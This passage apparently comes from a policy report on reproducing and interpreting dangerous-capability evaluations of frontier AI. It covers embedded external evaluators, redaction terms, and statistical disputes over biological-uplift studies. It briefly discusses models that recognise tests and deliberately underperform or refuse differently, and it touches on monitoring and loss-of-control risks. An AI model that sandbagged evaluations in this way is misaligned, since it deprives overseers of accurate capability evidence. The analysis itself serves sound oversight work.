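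Many of the institutes' capability tests are also new, including CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench and AISI's simulated network attack. Readers can compare results from these tests with a developer's score on a public hacking benchmark only loosely, by checking whether both indicate a strong or a weak model.

METR measures how well models work as autonomous agents, using its own tasks, which differ from those developers typically use. After one METR evaluation of an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested to METR that the findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues give this attestation as an example of the lowest level of disclosure about internal tests.

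In this attestation, the developer vouched for its own unpublished results, whereas STREAM rewards attestations in which an outside party vouches for details the developer has withheld. The developer's statement still has some value, because a false one would be embarrassing if it came out. But "didn't contradict" can cover a wide range of outcomes, including no successes in 50 attempts for one team and two in 50 for the other. The attestation would have been much more informative if it had included both scores and the number of attempts behind each.

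METR has also checked a developer's reasoning without rerunning its tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and other unpublished data to assess the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15th models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is a test of inferential reproducibility because METR drew its own conclusions from largely the same evidence. The review concerns AI research rather than biological or cyber attacks, but a review of a biology result could work the same way.

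### AEF-1 and the embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it applies each part. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. It publishes the scaffold, tools and settings behind its results, as well as which model versions it could use and for how long. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

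The standard is useful for a rerun because it treats the evaluator's access as part of the method. A second team with four weeks on a helpful-only model would know not to expect the same result as a team with four days on the public product. However, the standard makes exceptions for hazardous content and intellectual property, so a report can follow it and still leave out the prompt.

In September 2026, several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, responded with five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ. Companies should also let evaluators publish their findings and evidence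 after a time-limited redaction process, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The terms that the evaluators and companies have described differ considerably.

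| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many stored transcripts | Defined access during training, evaluation and internal use |
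| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results for internal-only models | Apollo can explain its conditions and limitations publicly |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised Anthropic's power to redact. Both accounts are accurate, and how much the public learns depends on how Anthropic uses that power.

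Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. This matters for dangerous-capability testing because SecureBio is the biology specialist among them. METR's recent work with Anthropic has dealt with AI research, while Apollo and Transluce are examining alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. The deepest access announced in 2026 therefore hasn't gone mainly to tests of biological or cyber attacks.

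OpenAI's programme drew criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot didn't meet the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. He also thought the pilot plausibly satisfied OpenAI's separate commitments under a White House agreement.

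The evaluator Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

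Transluce's terms let its staff test at least one internal-only model but publish results only for released ones. If the internal model did worse, readers would see only the better result, which could distort the public record even if every published sentence is true. The committee would know about the worse result, but an outside researcher trying to reproduce the overall finding wouldn't.

### Access and evidence

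A week after the open letter, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The distinction between access and evidence in the Brookings title is useful for reproducibility. If six people could use a company's internal tools, they had an opportunity to find the truth, but a reader who wants to check their conclusion also needs to know what they did and saw.

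METR's work in 2026 shows that an evaluator can see much more evidence than it can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access to unpublished data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

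METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also published an unusually candid table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the argument depends on something hidden. They still can't check the hidden evidence, and checking would be valuable because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

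Evaluators' rules address part of this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow the release of evidence as well as findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. It calls this "meta-transparency", which helps readers judge how much weight to give a conclusion. However, describing the missing evidence in detail doesn't replace it, and Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency.

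Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing is incomplete without access of this kind. A test of the final checkpoint can't catch harm that occurs while the company is still using the model internally. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone would reveal. The argument is strong for loss-of-control risks, Apollo's main concern, but weaker for misuse by customers, who only get the released product. For a test of whether that product can help someone make a pathogen, a good description and a stable snapshot may help evaluators more than working in the developer's office.

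When the evidence has to remain private, a second evaluator could examine it under the same conditions. If the second evaluator reached the same conclusion without having seen the first's, the public would have some assurance of inferential reproducibility without seeing the data. The several embedded organisations that the open letter calls for could do this, but only if their assignments overlap. OpenAI's announced assessors are mostly looking at different things. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in comments reported by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

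Sound evidence may also have little visible effect. The Belfer Center study identified 179 findings of significant risk in outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86 per cent), the company had published no specific, proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. The true rate of inaction is probably lower, because companies may fix problems quietly or without giving credit. But if a developer doesn't say what it changed, a second team that fails to reproduce a worrying result cannot tell whether the first team was wrong or the developer has fixed the problem.

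### Is a rerun on the developer's systems independent?

Results reproducibility requires an independent study, but a team with independent judgement and finances can still use the developer's computers, scaffold and grader. Independence in judgement and finances protects against different errors than technical independence does.

Independent judgement depends largely on who pays and who controls the report. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from developers. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, and discloses when it does. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it provides computing power, devices and workspace. None of these arrangements is obviously corrupting, but free computing power would be expensive to replace, and an evaluator that depends on it may hesitate to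 offend the company that supplies it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, requiring waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum has a looser idea of independence. It says robustness assessments can involve a company's own staff if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. This could be very useful for finding mistakes, but it shouldn't count as an independent replication, since both teams have the same employer and the same interest in releasing the model.

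Shared materials are a subtler problem. The table compares two ways that an outside team could rerun the password test.

| What may have gone wrong in the original test | Rerun with the developer's scaffold and grader | Rerun with the outside team's own scaffold and grader |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had a lucky or unlucky run | Likely to show it, with enough attempts | Hard to separate from the effect of the new set-up |
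| The developer published its lowest score | Likely to show it, if the difference is large | Hard to separate from the effect of the new set-up |
| The grader accepts false passes | Will probably repeat the error | Can reveal it |
| The scaffold holds the model back | Will repeat the error | Can reveal it, if the new scaffold is better |
| The developer supplies the wrong snapshot | May repeat the error | May repeat the error |

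The two teams are less likely to both miss an ability if the second team builds its own scaffold. Suppose any one scaffold has a 20 per cent chance of being too weak to bring out an ability that the model has. If both teams use the same scaffold, the chance that both miss the ability is still 20 per cent, however many times they run the test. If they use separate scaffolds whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance falls to 4 per cent. In practice, the scaffolds will probably share some weaknesses, so the true figure would lie between 4 and 20 per cent.

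A rerun on the developer's set-up can therefore independently check the published score, but it is a poor independent check of the claim that the model lacks the ability. The outside team can improve the rerun, while keeping its results comparable with the developer's, by inspecting the scaffold's code, reading a random sample of transcripts and applying its own grader to the same answers.

When evaluators work on the developer's equipment, the developer may also be able to see what they do. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that discussions of access have focused on protecting the company's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. If a developer can watch an evaluator's queries, it may learn the private test items or prepare a response before the evaluator has finished. This hardly matters in an exact rerun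 of the developer's own test, since the developer already knows the items, but it matters much more when the evaluators run their own tests.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. While the parameters stay on the developer's servers, the outside team has to trust that the model it is testing is the one named in the report. Saved answers from the original test can reveal an accidental substitution, but they can't rule out a deliberate one, because the developer would have supplied those answers too. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest can auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice.

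## From a score to a conclusion about risk

An outside team with full access could rerun a developer's biology test, match the published score to within a point, and still conclude that the model is dangerous when the developer concluded that it is safe. Neither conclusion follows from the score alone. Both require further assumptions, and the two sides usually disagree about those.

### Three steps and their assumptions

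Getting from a benchmark score to a decision takes at least three inferences.

| Step | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to a capability | The test measures the ability of concern, and the testers brought out the model's best performance | The items are too narrow, the scaffold is weak, or the model holds back |
| From the capability to help for an attacker | The attacker lacks this ability, can get it from the model and can act on it | The attacker could have found the same help online, or doesn't know what to ask |
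| From the help to a decision | The extra harm is large enough to justify the cost of preventing it, or small enough to accept | Nobody knows how many people would try, or how many the safeguards would stop |

Weak scaffolds and small compute budgets are familiar reasons for the first step to fail. It can also fail because a model that recognises a test may answer worse than it could, or refuse requests that it would accept from an ordinary user. A rerun won't reveal this, because the model will probably recognise the items again and get the same score. More realistic tasks make recognition less likely, and extra training on the task can sometimes bring out an ability that the model didn't show. Neither method is certain to work, so when a model can tell tests from ordinary use, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

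Uplift studies test the second step. A model can have a dangerous ability yet provide little uplift, because the attacker already has the knowledge or because the obstacle is something else, such as a lack of laboratory skill.

The third step depends on values as well as facts. Let *p* be the probability that the model would seriously help attackers, *L* the loss to expect if it does, and *C* the cost of safeguards. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having when *pL* > *C*, or

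*p* > *C*/*L*.

Two people might agree that *p* is 5 per cent but disagree about whether the safeguards are worthwhile. One thinks the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, so that person's threshold is 1 per cent and the safeguards are worthwhile. The other thinks the loss would be ten times the cost, so the threshold is 10 per cent and the safeguards are not worthwhile. Further testing would settle the disagreement only if it moved *p* below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent.

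It is often unclear whether anyone took the third step. In its study of outside evaluations, the Belfer Center found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings it could track, and only one of those responses involved binding action.

### Different analyses of the same data

Honest analysts can disagree even about a simple factual question. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams chose their own methods, commented on one another's plans before seeing the other teams' results, and could then revise their analyses.

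Each team's answer can be expressed as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or age.

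These headline numbers make the disagreement look worse than it was. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for one of them ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The next highest estimate was 1.71. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but only one found the result significant, because its interval was narrower. Still, a reader who had seen only the analysis with a ratio of 1.02 would have formed a very different impression from a reader who had seen only the one with a ratio of 1.48.

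Neither the analysts' expertise nor their peers' ratings of the methods explained the variation. Silberzahn and colleagues also argue that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, wouldn't have removed it. Preregistration stops an analyst from choosing a method because of its result, but 29 analysts could still each register a different reasonable method. Discussion seems to have helped more. After the teams saw and debated all the results, the standard deviation of their leaders' beliefs fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale. Of the analysts, 78 per cent agreed that the relationship was positive but its cause unknown, though some of the convergence in both measures may have been conformity.

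The choice of settings can have a similar effect in machine learning. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, retrained a text-summarising model whose developers had reported that it outperformed an older one. When they compared the best version of each, the new model scored 44.72 and the older one 44.15 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. When they included all 30 combinations of the new model's training settings and random seeds, its average was 41.06, about three points below the older model. Both differences were statistically significant.

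To measure how much such choices matter, Hagmann and colleagues used a reliability coefficient,

φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_Δ),

where σ²_s is the variance between the texts that the model had to summarise and σ²_Δ is the variance from everything else, including the settings. On three versions of the overlap measure, φ was 56, 63 and 48 per cent, which a common scale rates as moderate, moderate and poor. One training setting accounted for 8 to 28 per cent of the variance, and the random seed for less than 1 per cent. Rerunning the training with new seeds alone would therefore have made the result look much more robust than it was.

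The new model was better with the best settings but not on average. For a dangerous capability, the threat model determines which of these results matters. An attacker who can search for good settings, or copy them from someone else, will get close to the best result, while a casual user will get closer to the average. The average also depends on which settings the analyst includes, and Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that there are no formal criteria for choosing the range.

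### Rule-out and rule-in thresholds

An evaluator concludes that a model lacks an ability if its score is below the rule-out threshold, and that it has the ability if its score is above the rule-in threshold. The two thresholds usually differ, and many tests can support only one of them.

If expert performance is the rule-out threshold, as Reed and colleagues suggest, a developer couldn't use the Virology Capabilities Test to rule out the ability in OpenAI's o3, which scored twice as high as the experts. But the score doesn't establish that o3 has the ability either, because no written test can show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. SecureBio also notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions, which makes the threshold less reliable because their average depends partly on which questions they were given.

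People easily mistake a failure to rule out a dangerous capability for a finding that the model has it, or a failure to demonstrate one for a finding that the model lacks it. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Luca Righetti, who also worked on the STREAM reporting standard, criticised OpenAI for something like the second mistake. OpenAI had concluded that its o1-preview model couldn't replace the hands-on skills a novice would need, and cited multiple-choice tests as proxies. Righetti replied that such tests support the conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them. On one of them, o1-preview had scored at least as well as experts, so that test was no evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been true.

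Evaluators need to fix thresholds before they see the scores, because people can defend a threshold above or below almost any score. If a model scores 24 per cent, a developer that wants to release it can justify a threshold of 30, and a critic can justify one of 20. Evaluators also need to choose the statistic in advance, such as which of the two ways of counting successes to use in the password test.

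A threshold fixed in advance can still be badly chosen, and a score close to it is inconclusive. If the threshold were 40 per cent, one run could score 44 and another 38 by chance, as in the earlier example. A sensible rule therefore specifies what the developer will do when the interval around the score includes the threshold. For a safety claim, the cautious choice is to treat the ability as not ruled out.

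### The dispute over GPT-4 and biological threats

One of the first large uplift studies shows how far conclusions can diverge. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people who had GPT-4.

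Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the differences weren't statistically significant.

The lack of significance depended on a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a significant difference by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each of ten would have to reach 0.5 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its post that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction.

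Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong for this study. It guards against searching through unrelated results for a significant one, but here the researchers had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus has the better argument, because a single test of total accuracy needs no correction. According to the footnote, that test would have been significant.

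The study was also small, so the correction left it able to detect only large differences reliably. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for ten comparisons, the difference has to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire" and noted that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this setting. The correction was therefore an odd choice, because it reduces false positives by allowing more false negatives.

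Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group had more able experts by chance, it would tend to score higher on every task. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's threshold of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without GPT-4. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 17 per cent of the time.

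Other readers drew further conclusions from the same study. One online summary stated in its title that the OpenAI report "also finds no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of bioterrorism attacks. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even OpenAI's wording might overstate the result, because the study tested access to information, not the creation of a threat.

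These readers disagreed about different steps. The "no effect" summary treated a non-significant result as evidence that there was no effect, an error at the first step. Walsh doubted the second step, from finding information to making something dangerous. Marcus disagreed with OpenAI partly about the statistics and partly about the third step, because he thought helping even one malicious expert could be catastrophic. A larger study might have settled the statistical question, but not the disagreements about the second and third steps.

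The experts in the study gained more from GPT-4 on average than the students did, but the two groups used different versions of it. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. By OpenAI's count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, from the missing safeguards, or from both, so the study can't show whether experts gain more than students from the same model.

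### Easy tests reassure and hard tests alarm

OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10 was fairly arbitrary, as Righetti (2024) observed in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. Righetti argued that the tests of the time could show that a model was probably safe if it failed, but could not establish that it was dangerous if it passed, because sceptics could say that the test was still much easier than making a weapon. Evaluators would then design a slightly harder test.

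An example with invented figures illustrates the argument. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could teach a beginner to make a biological weapon. An easy test measures knowledge that any such model would need. Dangerous models pass it 95 per cent of the time, and harmless ones 60 per cent of the time. A hard test requires beginners to complete real laboratory work with the model's help. Dangerous models pass it 50 per cent of the time, and harmless ones 2 per cent of the time.

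| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | 1.4% |
| Passes the easy test | 15% |
| Fails the hard test | 5.4% |
| Passes the hard test | 74% |

Failing the easy test is very reassuring, but passing it means little. On the hard test, a pass is more informative than a failure. A failure only about halves the estimated risk, because the participants may have failed for reasons that wouldn't stop a better-prepared attacker.

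Righetti worried that models might pass every existing test before anyone had built a convincing one. Strong safeguards are expensive, and decision-makers may not accept them on the evidence of a quiz, so a dangerous model could be on sale with no evidence strong enough to justify restricting it. Righetti therefore wanted experts to agree in advance on a test hard enough for its results to justify action. The proposed "gold standard" was a randomised trial in which non-experts would each get $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus, with half of them using AI.

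People would still have to agree on what result was alarming. Righetti asked whether 5 per cent of participants succeeding would be enough, or whether it would take 50 per cent. A commenter noted that both groups might succeed often, which would be bad news about biological risk but would show that safeguards on the model wouldn't help much.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial that came much closer to this standard than any written test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind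 and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the primary outcome, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began.

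| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

A company could cite the first row as evidence that its models don't help novices, while a critic could cite the third as evidence that they do. The researchers named the primary outcome in advance, so readers know which row the trial was mainly about. But that row is the least informative, because only nine people completed the core tasks.

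Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Both pairs of figures imply that models roughly double the success rate. The trial clearly ruled out the predicted rates but not the doubling, because the 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

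After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect was positive. Participants with AI access also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than a preregistered one, but other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates. AI access therefore most likely helped modestly, though the trial is also compatible with no effect.

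### Do benchmarks overstate the risk?

Hong and colleagues chose the models in the trial partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet participants who could use o3 every day completed the core tasks no more often than those who couldn't. Anyone who treated the benchmark as a measure of danger would have expected a much larger effect.

The trial suggests several reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These are failures at the second step, where a model has a capability but the novice doesn't benefit from it. The transcripts also show a failure at the first step. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, which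 a high score on a troubleshooting test hadn't shown they could do.

The trial's results do not show that current models are safe. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Models have improved greatly since then. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, or what people could do with specialised tools built on a model.

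The choice of users matters as much as the age of the models. Forty per cent of participants with AI access never uploaded an image, although most questions on the virology benchmark include one. Better-trained users might have got more help from the models. But participants who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The trial also provides no evidence about experienced biologists, who can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills. There are far fewer of them than novices, but they may need much less help to become dangerous.

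Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The five people who completed the core tasks with only the internet therefore didn't show that they could do the whole job alone.

In Righetti's terms, the trial was a fairly hard test that the models of 2025 didn't pass. It is good evidence that a benchmark score can't substitute for measuring uplift, but weak evidence that a newer model is harmless. A developer that cites it for the latter purpose should say how its own model and likely attackers differ from the models and participants in the trial.

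### What others need to check the inference

A reader can check a safety argument only if the developer states each step separately. "The model scored below our threshold, so we consider the risk low" combines all three steps, so a reader who disagrees can't tell which assumption to challenge. The thresholds and falsification conditions that McCaslin and colleagues ask for would help, but a developer can supply them without explaining why it chose the threshold.

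For the password test, a developer could publish an argument like this before running anything:

- The claim concerns an untrained person who works alone for a weekend with publicly available software.
- The developer will treat the ability as absent only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the share of similar servers broken into at least once in ten attempts is below 20 per cent.
- It chose 20 per cent because it estimates that, below this level, the model would add little to the free hacking tools such a person already has, and it publishes that estimate.
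- If the interval reaches 20 per cent, it will keep its filters on and have outsiders test them before release.
- It will withdraw the claim if anyone gets a higher result with a set-up that such a person could obtain.

A critic could now object that an attacker would make 100 attempts, or that the estimate for existing tools is too high. Each objection is to a specific assumption, and the developer can answer it with evidence.

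The developer should also publish the results of reasonable analyses it didn't choose. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's conclusion largely because OpenAI had disclosed in a footnote that a different test would have given a significant result. Readers of the Active Site trial can compare the results for all participants with those for regular attenders because the researchers reported both. Without these alternative results, others have to accept the developer's analysis or repeat the study.

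A more direct check is to give several independent analysts the same scores and transcripts, and ask each for a conclusion before they see anyone else's. Agreement would be evidence of inferential reproducibility, while the spread of any differing answers would show how much the published conclusion depends on who did the analysis. The football project took about 20 months, far too long for a model release, but three analysts with a defined question could probably finish in a week or two. They could work under confidentiality if the transcripts are hazardous.

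Once a model is too capable for its developer to rule out dangerous capabilities, the developer can no longer rely on a low test score and has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The evidence that matters then is how often attackers get past the safeguards, how quickly the company notices, and what the attackers can do before it responds. To judge whether the developer's conclusion follows, outsiders need access to the safeguards or to a trustworthy account of attempts to break them.
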